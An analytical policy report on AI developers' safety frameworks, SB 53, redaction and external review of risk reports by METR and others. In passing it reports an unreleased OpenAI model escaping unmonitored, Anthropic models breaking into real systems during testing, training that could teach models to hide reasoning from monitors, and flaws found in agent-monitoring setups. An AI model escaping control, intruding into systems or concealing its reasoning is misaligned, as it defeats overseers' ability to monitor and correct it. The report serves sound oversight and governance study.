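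Tyler Johnson, the founder of the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had reached the threshold. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have the required safeguards in place before continuing. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and said the company was conducting a thorough review with external advisers and would then publish a technical report.

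Johnson also acknowledged that OpenAI could contest this reading, because the threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack qualified. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, responded that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked. Outsiders could raise a serious question about whether the incident was Critical, but OpenAI's wording was too vague for them to answer it.

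A partial answer came on August 7. IT Brief New Zealand quotes OpenAI as saying that it had assessed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower "High" threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, describes a different model, Astra, as the first the company had designated Critical. This implies that the unreleased model in the July incident never received that rating.

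The lack of a rating does not show whether the model should have had one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the company had not been monitoring the escaped model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model (Fortune, 2026).

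### How often has public text led to correction?

The critics' case assumes that companies change course when outsiders catch them breaking a published promise. The record is mixed.

Outsiders have sometimes obtained information, but late. In spring 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card, despite its earlier public commitments to report on safety. It told Fortune (2025) on April 2 that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later it had still not published a card. The report appeared almost a month after the model did, according to the campaign group PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*. On April 28, Google added a mention of "third party external testers", without naming them. Pressure may have hastened these disclosures, but they remained incomplete. In the Deep Think case, Google might have published the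 same results without pressure, since it was about to release Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

Companies have also rejected the critics' reading. xAI defended its release of Grok Code Fast 1, and OpenAI defended its release of another coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, when critics accused the company in February 2026 of skipping safeguards. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49% on the honesty test, just under the published limit of 50%. The limit may have pushed xAI to make the model more honest, or only to get it under 50% on that test, and the score alone can't show which.

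OpenAI's treatment of Astra is better evidence that a public text can constrain a company. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in the model and would slow its development until it had the right safeguards, as the Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security controls. It released the model on September 3 with a Critical rating and protections that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened.

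However, the slowdown began with OpenAI's own tests rather than an outsider's complaint. It came two weeks after the public dispute over the July incident, and that dispute may have made the company more cautious. OpenAI also kept its promise to publish a technical report, which appeared on August 26 with OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a separate report by METR. By then OpenAI had announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because the framework no longer fitted the models the company was building.

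No company conceded a breach or withdrew its model in response to the disputes that outsiders started. But these are a handful of cases that watchdogs and journalists chose to pursue, and they probably understate the effect of publication, because a company that runs a test because outsiders might notice its absence creates no controversy to count. Precise wording has not guaranteed correction either. xAI's limit was a plain number, and the company still argued that the limit did not apply.

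## The case for keeping operative detail inside the company

Defenders of internal procedures sometimes conflate the claim that the public should not see operative detail with the claim that the state should not be able to penalize a company for departing from it. A company can accept either claim without the other. A redacted pass mark is probably still binding, but the adherence duty does not cover one published in a voluntary policy.

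The arguments about security and cost support secrecy. The arguments about speed and mistaken commitments support leaving companies free to change course, which they could do in public. The argument about candor gives some support to both secrecy and flexibility.

### Helping attackers

Some safety documents would help an attacker defeat the safeguards they describe. Anthropic, for example, screens users' prompts and the model's answers with classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. A list of the attacks that got past the classifiers in testing would save an attacker a lot of work.

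A less obvious risk of publishing safety procedures is that AI models may learn from them. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an Anthropic experiment in which training models on statements such as "Claude often reward hacks" (cheats on the measure of success instead of doing the task) changed their behavior, even when the text contained no instructions for cheating. A detailed public account of how a model might escape control could conceivably have a similar effect. But the experiment used up to 150 million tokens (fragments of words), far more text than any safety framework contains, and further training could reduce the effect. The post recommends discretion only about threats that are highly novel, non-obvious or particularly catastrophic.

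The best reply is that most operative detail is useless to an attacker. Knowing that a company retests its models every three months, or which officer approves a release, doesn't make it easier to build a weapon. Even a limit of five successful attacks per 1,000 attempts would be of little help, since an attacker can try a released model directly.

SB 53 allows a company worried about attackers to include sensitive detail in its framework and redact it from the published version. Security concerns therefore don't justify leaving the detail out of the framework or escaping the duty to follow it.

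### Keeping up with the technology

Test methods go out of date quickly. *Anthropic: Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) described Anthropic's first months under its voluntary policy. The company had found that each generation of models brought unexpected abilities, and it warned that overly specific requirements were unlikely to last. For security, it preferred to state which attackers its protections should stop and choose the controls later, when outside experts and the board could review a detailed list.

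Biological risk is one area where a fixed test can be a problem. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of the policy, said it had supported an extensive laboratory trial because quick tests could no longer establish how dangerous its models were. By the time such a trial finishes, more powerful models are available. If a legally binding framework required one before every release, the company would have to either accept long delays or rely on results for an older model.

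Critics can reply that SB 53 lets a company change its methods first and publish any material change within 30 days afterward. Published voluntary policies can also change quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 8, less than five months after version 3.0.

Large changes are harder. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, began pushing for it in February 2025, a year before it appeared. In his personal account of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he calls this "a very long and effortful process" and complains that many people treat any loosening of a commitment as dishonorable. The policy was voluntary, so no statute caused the delay. Companies may therefore hesitate to publish specific rules even where they face no legal penalty for breaking them.

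Some friction in changing the rules is useful, though, because a company can also change them to suit itself. Anthropic's early policy used "red-line" tests, which indicated a dangerous ability, and easier "yellow-line" tests, which gave early warning. If a model passed a yellow-line test, Anthropic had to pause until it had stronger protections or had designed new tests showing that the model was still below the red line. Designing new tests makes sense if the yellow-line test was too easy, but it also gives a company under commercial pressure a way to avoid the pause.

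*Asks for Anthropic*, an outsider's list of requests to the company, alleged that Anthropic had made such a change without officially updating its policy, by substantially raising the level of autonomy that would trigger stricter protections and relabeling the old threshold a yellow line. The list's author admitted to not having looked into the matter closely. Outsiders could raise the question only because Anthropic had published the earlier threshold.

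The need to change rules quickly is a good reason to make them easy to amend but a weaker reason to hide them, since a company can publish an amendment on the day it takes effect.

### Writing for colleagues or for litigants

A tester needs an exact limit on successful attacks, but a lawyer reviewing the same rule for publication has a reason to prefer a phrase like "sufficiently robust", because the company might exceed an exact limit.

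Anthropic staff describe a milder version of this caution even when they face no legal threat. In the discussion under *Asks for Anthropic*, Hatfield-Dodds described running public comments past several colleagues and often redrafting them, because it is hard to keep confidences without misleading readers. On another occasion, Hatfield-Dodds called other people's loose paraphrases "a strong disincentive from any public engagement".

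Karnofsky's experience is evidence against keeping this detail internal, because having a public audience made Anthropic's staff more careful. When Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025, it wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it thought the safeguards were good enough. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found that writing it brought together information from many parts of the company and exposed the weakest points in its argument. Later, when colleagues proposed exempting a customer from the classifiers or changing how the classifiers worked, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain the decision in its next update.

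That report was voluntary and came before SB 53 became law. Karnofsky's example shows that people can write usefully for the public, but they might have been more guarded if the state could have enforced every sentence as a duty. So the candor argument is a stronger objection to penalties than to publication.

The case for secrecy also depends on internal documents staying internal. An attorney general can seek them in an investigation, and lawsuits eventually exposed the tobacco companies' private research. If a company's manual sets a limit of five successful attacks and the company releases a model after nine, the manual could embarrass it, whatever its public framework said. Lawyers who worry about this have a reason to make the manual vague too.

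### The cost of publishing, and what it proves

The 2024 Anthropic post mentioned a new policy that let employees anonymously report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, but it did not include the new policy's text. One reader asked why, and could think of no harm in sharing the details except that they might look weak.

An Anthropic employee, almost certainly Hatfield-Dodds, gave two reasons for keeping the document internal. First, publishing it "doesn't mean much compared to whether it's actually implemented and upheld", and the employee said staff did treat reporting as a real option. Second, reviewing internal documents for release "eats a bunch of time", and someone might seize on a misinterpretation.

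The reader answered that a company could publish as much as Anthropic had while running a weak or fake system, so publishing the details would help even if sensitive parts were redacted. But the reader largely withdrew the suggestion that secrecy implied a bad policy, conceding that companies get too little credit for sharing good ones. The reader proposed showing such policies to an external auditor, who would publish an opinion. Another reader doubted that publication would do much harm, since the worst outcome seemed to be a few people criticizing a fairly good policy.

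Anthropic's first reason is correct, but it supports secrecy less than it seems to. Publishing a rule does not show that staff follow it, but neither does keeping it secret, and secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing what following the rule would involve. In the *Asks for Anthropic* discussion, one critic complained of repeatedly hearing that the company's conduct "wouldn't seem so bad" to someone who knew what was happening behind the scenes, a claim the critic had no way to check.

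The company later changed its mind about this document. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies in a survey why they kept their whistleblowing policies private, the company said it expected to share more soon. That December, about nineteen months after the exchange, it published the policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) shows what outsiders gained. AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish these policies, could now see that reports went to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, or to its president if they were about that officer. It could also ask which research partners the policy covered, and on what legal basis Anthropic described internal reports as protected from retaliation. But AIWI agreed with the employee's main point, calling policies "statements – not action" and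 asking for figures on how often people used the system and what happened to them afterward.

The argument that disclosure is burdensome is stronger when a company must produce documents repeatedly. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that SB 53's quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments could become a formality, because companies must file them even when nothing has changed. A test manual that changes weekly would also take more work to publish than a reporting policy that rarely changes. This burden is a reason to publish selectively, but it doesn't affect whether a company should have to obey the rules it publishes.

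### Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments

Since September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had relied on if-then commitments that tied each level of a model's ability to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause if those safeguards were not ready.

Karnofsky had worked with METR on the idea of such policies. One aim was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, since they would be embarrassed to miss a standard they had set in public. He thinks this worked for ASL-3, which was meant to stop people with modest resources from using Anthropic's models to make chemical or biological weapons. Many teams with other priorities had to help make the models resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same resistance without something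 very much like the policy.

The policy never fully defined the next level, but people generally understood it to require protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting it to similar effect. He did not think Anthropic should do this alone while competitors continued.

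The prospect of such a damaging pause created the pressure to declare that a model lacked a capability. Karnofsky felt similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track.

Ambiguous test results make this pressure more dangerous. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. The tests do not show that the risk is high either. The company introduced the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, and more than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, Karnofsky still saw no compelling evidence of high risk. Staff have a strong incentive to avoid a conclusion that would stop the company's work when the evidence is this ambiguous.

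Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that the company can miss without having to pause, and regular Risk Reports on how dangerous its models are. Karnofsky expects the reports to be more honest because an alarming conclusion no longer triggers a drastic consequence. He compares the new goals to a runner trying for a personal best, which he says makes the runner faster than trying for a world record.

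Karnofsky's account is often useful to defenders of thin frameworks, but it does not support secrecy. Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to less but tells the public more about the risks of its models. It reduces the pressure on test results by removing the drastic consequence of a bad one. A company that writes a vague threshold into its designated framework keeps that consequence and makes the trigger harder to identify. Its staff would still have a reason to understate what a model can do, and outsiders would find it harder to notice if they did.

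The strongest objection to the change concerns trust. A commenter under Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and considered the revision a broken promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical reply, asks how much Anthropic benefited from people who acted on its promises. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for giving the impression of a firm commitment, although the policy had always allowed revisions. Hatfield-Dodds, also writing in a personal capacity, argues that updating a policy is completely different from violating it. That is true of the text, but little comfort to anyone who relied on the old version.

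### Honest limits and the risk of imitation

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, gives a cautiously favorable assessment. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, published it, but Williams and Freund speak only for themselves. Their first reaction was rather negative because dropping the pause commitment made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks.

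Williams and Freund changed their minds after considering Anthropic's alternatives. Anthropic could keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and use an escape clause that let it proceed when competitors lacked similar safeguards, but then it would be tempted to argue that its own model added little risk. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. Williams and Freund preferred the last option because they judged honesty about constraints to be better than commitments a company will not follow. They reached this view partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

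They worry that some other companies may cite version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting its Roadmap or Risk Reports. Many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Karnofsky is more hopeful. He concedes that the policy's text doesn't force a company to write good reports, but he expects outsiders to compare the reports and press the weaker companies to improve. This depends on those companies publishing enough to compare.

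Williams and Freund also say that Anthropic could have made more firm commitments, such as promising a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or requiring board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. These promises are specific and relatively undemanding, and a company can keep them whatever its competitors do. They weaken the argument that rapid change forces companies to be vague, because a company controls its own staffing and approvals even when it cannot predict what its next model will do.

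They add that the new system still relies largely on self-reporting, because Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides alone what to redact except in narrow circumstances that require outside review.

### Flexible law and vague frameworks

Dean Ball defends SB 53's flexibility on the grounds that policymakers cannot keep up with the technology. That is a reason not to write a particular test or pass mark into a statute, since laws take longer to change than company policies and a badly chosen pass mark would bind every developer at once.

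Anthropic made a similar case when it published its designated framework under SB 53. It praised the law for leaving developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures, and proposed a federal law that would require public frameworks without trying "to lock in specific technical approaches". The proposal would also make it illegal for a company to lie about complying with its framework.

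That last provision is a truthfulness duty. Anthropic's list of the proposal's main points does not include a separate duty to follow the framework, like California's. Suppose a company published its limit of five successful attacks and released a model after nine. If the law contained only the truthfulness duty, the company would break the law by claiming to have met its limit, but not by admitting that it hadn't. It would then have less reason to keep the number out of its framework. But the state could not penalize a company that broke a safety promise and admitted it.

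Ball's argument about who should write technical rules is persuasive, but it doesn't imply that the rules should be vague. A company that runs the tests knows far more than a legislature about which results should worry it, and a flexible law relies on the company to put that knowledge into its framework. If the statute leaves the standard to the company and the company's framework says only "sufficiently robust", the state has no standard it can enforce.

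Lawmakers could also make specific promises less risky for companies by extending SB 53's good-faith exception, which covers statements, to honest failures to follow a framework. This would address much of the concern about litigation, and the state could still act against a company that knowingly ignored its published limit.

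## The case for showing the detail to regulators and reviewers

Some observers accept companies keeping safety details from the public, as long as an independent reviewer reads them and can say publicly whether the company's account is fair. For example, a developer could keep its limit of five successful attacks private, and the public would still learn from the reviewer that nine attacks had succeeded and the developer had released the model anyway.

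The value of a reviewer's assurance depends on who chose the reviewer, what the reviewer saw, what the reviewer may publish and who can block publication.

### Bank resolution plans

US banking regulators have run a system of this kind for more than a decade. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, requires the largest banks to write resolution plans, or "living wills", explaining how they could go bankrupt without bringing down the financial system. Each plan has a public section and a confidential one, and the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation read both. If they jointly find a plan not credible and the bank does not fix it, they can impose stricter capital rules or limit the bank's growth.

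The public section lists the bank's main businesses and legal entities and outlines its strategy for an orderly failure. Readers can't easily judge whether the strategy would work, because most of the detailed estimates of the cash and capital the bank would need are confidential. In April 2016, the regulators jointly rejected the plans of five large banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, and published letters describing what was wrong. Readers of the public sections would have struggled to predict which five plans the regulators would reject. In June 2024, the regulators said they had found weaknesses in how four of the largest banks planned to unwind their derivatives, and disclosed that they disagreed about how serious Citigroup's weakness was.

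The public probably learned more about whether a plan was good enough from the regulators' letters than from the public sections of the banks' plans, but the letters still left questions unanswered. In 2016, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called on the regulators to disclose more about how they judged the plans.

A bank can't choose its regulators, withhold the confidential section from them or veto their letters. Few of the arrangements in AI place all three limits on the company.

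### Anthropic's rules for redaction and review

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy has contained rules on redaction and outside review since version 3.0 in February 2026. These rules apply to the Risk Reports, which the company must publish every three to six months.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic must disclose each redaction in the public copy and try to give a brief reason, though it warns that many reasons will be "very high-level". It may redact to comply with the law, to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, or for reasons the policy doesn't list, whereas SB 53 permits redactions only on the grounds it lists.

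An external reviewer sees much more than the public. Anthropic may withhold a passage from the reviewer only to comply with a legal prohibition or preserve its legal rights, not merely because it is sensitive or might leak. The reviewer comments on the report's evidence and reasoning. The reviewer also comments on whether the stated reasons for the redactions are sound, whether the redactions balance the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any hidden passage matters to a point on which the reviewer disagrees with Anthropic. Reviewers may not disclose confidential information, but the policy otherwise allows them to publish freely, including about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

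However, the policy requires a full review only when two conditions hold. First, the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is "highly capable", meaning that it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Second, the public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust (which appoints board members) can each decide that a report meets the second condition.

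Anthropic has strengthened some of these rules and loosened others. Under version 3.1, it only had to consult the board and the trust when choosing reviewers. Version 3.2, which took effect on April 29, required the trust's approval and let the trust request a review even when the policy did not require one. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose redactions, which it had already done in its previous Risk Report. But it also narrowed access to the unredacted report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. Under the policy, these readers are expected to object if the public version hides too much, so the change left fewer people able to do so. Version 3.4 also lets Anthropic divide a report among several reviewers, so no single outsider has to read all of it.

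### What METR learned from the private versions

METR tested this kind of review before Anthropic wrote it into the policy. It read a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage Anthropic's work or help cause a catastrophe in other ways. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes small redactions of details such as how Anthropic trained its models and filtered their training data. METR confirmed that the public version marked every redaction, and found the redactions justified on balance. It also asked Anthropic to summarize some hidden evidence about how the models differed from earlier ones, and Anthropic added some of it to the public report.

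The most useful result was a correction about training. Developers monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and training that penalizes suspicious reasoning could teach the model to hide it. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An outsider with only the public version could hardly have prompted that correction.

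METR interviewed only one employee to test Anthropic's answers, and it could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much it had scaled up training between models.

The next review covered Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the public version of the report had five redactions, four of them labeled as intellectual property. METR thought that one of those four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. It judged that none of the five redacted passages, if disclosed, would have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk.

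This is valuable reassurance about the redactions, but METR did not judge the omissions. Anthropic had privately answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, and METR did not assess whether the company should have included those answers in the report. The gap was larger in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, which covers the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report about AI automating research. METR had no specific redactions to examine in that section, but the section relied substantially on unpublished evidence, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A company that omits information instead of redacting it can therefore avoid both an external reviewer's judgment on its secrecy and the duty to explain itself to the public.

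The May review showed how unpublished evidence can mislead. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Five people first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had miscounted a missing response as a negative one, and expected the company to correct the public report.

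METR considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of reports that the model had automated research during months of public use. The review appeared nine weeks after it officially began, so it could inform later decisions but not the decision to release Opus 4.6.

### Reviewers inside the companies

METR's next assessment went much deeper. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR placed roughly two and a half full-time-equivalent staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending in late October. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

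In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, Anthropic described employee-like access for six METR staff and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this confidential information could help other developers move faster. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that they depended on hidden evidence, and list the important evidence it could and could not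 discuss.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the public version of the August Risk Report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and judged it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

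The difference matters because the threshold that makes external review compulsory also refers to a doubling in the rate of progress. A company that concludes it is just below a doubling can decide it does not need a reviewer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

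Here METR, an external reviewer, read both versions and told the public where they differed, which is what supporters of private detail hope for. But the public still has to trust METR. On November 27, the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Irish operations, declined in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

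Preparing material for a reviewer can also uncover problems. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth break-in in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

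OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay in publication. A request is weaker than a veto, but after a long delay a finding might appear only once the company has released the model.

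Reviewers who work with a company's systems can find faults that no document describes. In October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its AI agents internally. METR's *Updates* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, as a METR employee had at Anthropic in March. Even an accurate summary of either company's monitoring procedures might not have revealed these vulnerabilities.

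### Readers with a legal right of access

The EU AI Office can get the detail without waiting for a company to offer it. Companies that have signed the EU Code must give it unredacted frameworks and detailed Model Reports. The AI Act also lets the Commission demand further documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the office must protect trade secrets, and the Code has no equivalent of the bank regulators' letters, since nothing in it requires the office to tell the public whether a company's published summary is fair.

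Illinois gives the public something closer to those letters. From 2028, each large developer must publish its independent auditor's report. But the developer chooses the auditor and redacts the report before the public or the state receives it, so officials may have no way of knowing whether the developer cut a serious criticism.

A third plan, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is a set of voluntary commitments backed by the federal government. In the accord, signed on September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) gives December 31 as the deadline for both. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

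| Arrangement | Who chooses the reader | What the reader sees | What the public gets | What the company can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review under Anthropic's policy | Anthropic, with its trust's approval | The Risk Report, with almost no redactions | The reviewer's commentary | Disclosure of confidential information; its board can also change the policy |
| METR staff at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | Internal data, documents and staff | METR's reports | Confidential passages, but not a whole report |
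| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI and each assessor, by agreement | Material within an agreed scope | The assessors' reports | Confidential passages; it can also request delays |
| Illinois auditor (from 2028) | The company | Unredacted published documents and other material needed for the audit | A redacted audit report | Passages it redacts from the report, but not the audit itself |
| EU AI Office | EU law | Unredacted frameworks and Model Reports, and more on request | No routine verdict | Passages that national security law requires it to redact |

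A company cannot cancel the Illinois audit or the AI Office's access the way it can let a voluntary agreement lapse when a reviewer becomes inconvenient. So far, though, the voluntary reviewers have told the public more. METR has published detailed disagreements with Anthropic, while the Illinois audits have not begun and the Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August.

### Dependence on the company

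METR needs Anthropic's permission to see the evidence, which could make it reluctant to criticize the company. Anthropic could also veto publication of the reviews that METR released in March and May 2026. It had the same power over the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined another part of the August report. METR says that it did not change its conclusions in the October review at Anthropic's request, and that the company made no redactions. In the March review, METR rephrased one minor point to reveal less about training.

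These examples suggest that Anthropic used its powers lightly, but readers cannot tell from published reviews how often a company blocks one. Anthropic reduced this problem during the March and May reviews by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never been published. In another METR project, by contrast, any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Companies could also redact that information, and METR explicitly noted a redaction only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it did not design the project to provide "robust accountability".

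By October, METR had secured the change it wanted most, an end to Anthropic's veto over reports by METR's embedded staff. Yet Anthropic redacted far more of the November assessment than of the earlier reviews. Both developments probably happened because deeper access showed METR more information that competitors would value.

METR has less financial reason to please AI companies than an auditor that relies on fees from a few of them. It takes no payment from Anthropic for this work, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

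In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed federal legislation that addresses this problem more directly than the Illinois law does. Developers would have to engage an evaluator with no financial interest in them, show it unredacted reports and answer its reasonable questions. The evaluator would publish a review. To prevent companies from seeking out the most lenient evaluator ("evaluator shopping"), an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The agency might eventually do the evaluations itself.

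Under the proposal, the public version of a risk report should also let readers follow most of the reasoning and reach much the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all of the company's information. By METR's account, Anthropic's August report may meet this standard on the overall risk from automated research. It does less well on how close the company was to its threshold, where METR reached a different conclusion based on the private evidence.

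### The people needed to read it

METR's assessment of one question at one company took about 27 weeks of full-time work. The EU AI Office would need about 25 full-time specialists to give ten developers the same attention once a year on each of the four main risks in the Code. When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned about 140 staff for all of the office's work, which also includes promoting AI innovation and overseeing other parts of the AI Act.

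A body of that size could hire twenty-five specialists, but the office would have to recruit people whom AI companies also want and can pay far more. It would also need staff with different kinds of knowledge. METR's May review did not examine in depth whether AI would automate its own research before other dangerous fields, because METR lacked the relevant expertise in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The Commission can hire outside experts to fill such gaps, though it may have to compete with the companies for the same few organizations.

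Every additional regulator or reviewer who sees the detail also has to protect it. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Anthropic's June proposal would require evaluators with privileged access to match their security to the sensitivity of what they hold, which small organizations may find hard to do.

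Regulators' access is still useful when a shortage of staff limits how closely they can check. A company that must hand over its test results cannot know which ones the AI Office will read closely, and an investigator can return to the results after an accident.

### Auditing a vague commitment

The earlier objection that an audit cannot make up for a standard with little content applies mainly to audits of compliance. Under Anthropic's policy, a third party assesses about once a year whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures, but this check does not cover "substantive outcomes". In a separate check, an external reviewer of a Risk Report assesses whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion about risk.

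In the example of the nine successful attacks, a compliance auditor would have little to test if the framework promised only "sufficiently robust" safeguards. But an external reviewer could look at the results, the kinds of attack and the harm each might enable, and say publicly that the safeguards were too weak. METR made this kind of judgment when it criticized the employee survey. Anthropic had broken no stated rule about conducting surveys, but its evidence did not support its conclusion.

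Audits of internal controls, which Illinois also requires, fall between the two because they can catch managers ignoring an unpublished limit. The standards due under the White House accord could strengthen these audits by giving auditors a text that the company did not write, but only if the standards are specific. A standard that requires only "appropriate" controls would recreate the original problem.

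A reviewer's judgment also needs consequences. METR found the evidence in the February Risk Report inadequate, but Anthropic had no legal duty to respond. Under one option in the company's June proposal, if an independent evaluator found that a developer's models posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards, a government agency could seek fines or stop the developer from releasing more models until it fixed the problem. A developer could then face a penalty for a dangerous model even if its public framework contained no commitment specific enough to break.

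## Whether developers have moved detail out of the binding text

If companies have moved operative detail out of their legally binding frameworks, those frameworks should be less specific than the companies' older or voluntary policies. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish both a legally binding framework and a voluntary policy, so the two can be compared.

### How specific frameworks were before SB 53

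Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one. The median score was 18%.

Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI drew up 65 criteria based on how industries such as nuclear power and aviation manage risk. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, decides which are acceptable, chooses safeguards and assigns responsibility. The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion and published the reasoning behind every score. A company earned more for writing "we will" than "we may consider".

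Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped write, came next with 24%, followed by Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each) and xAI (16%). Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have been much more specific without inventing anything.

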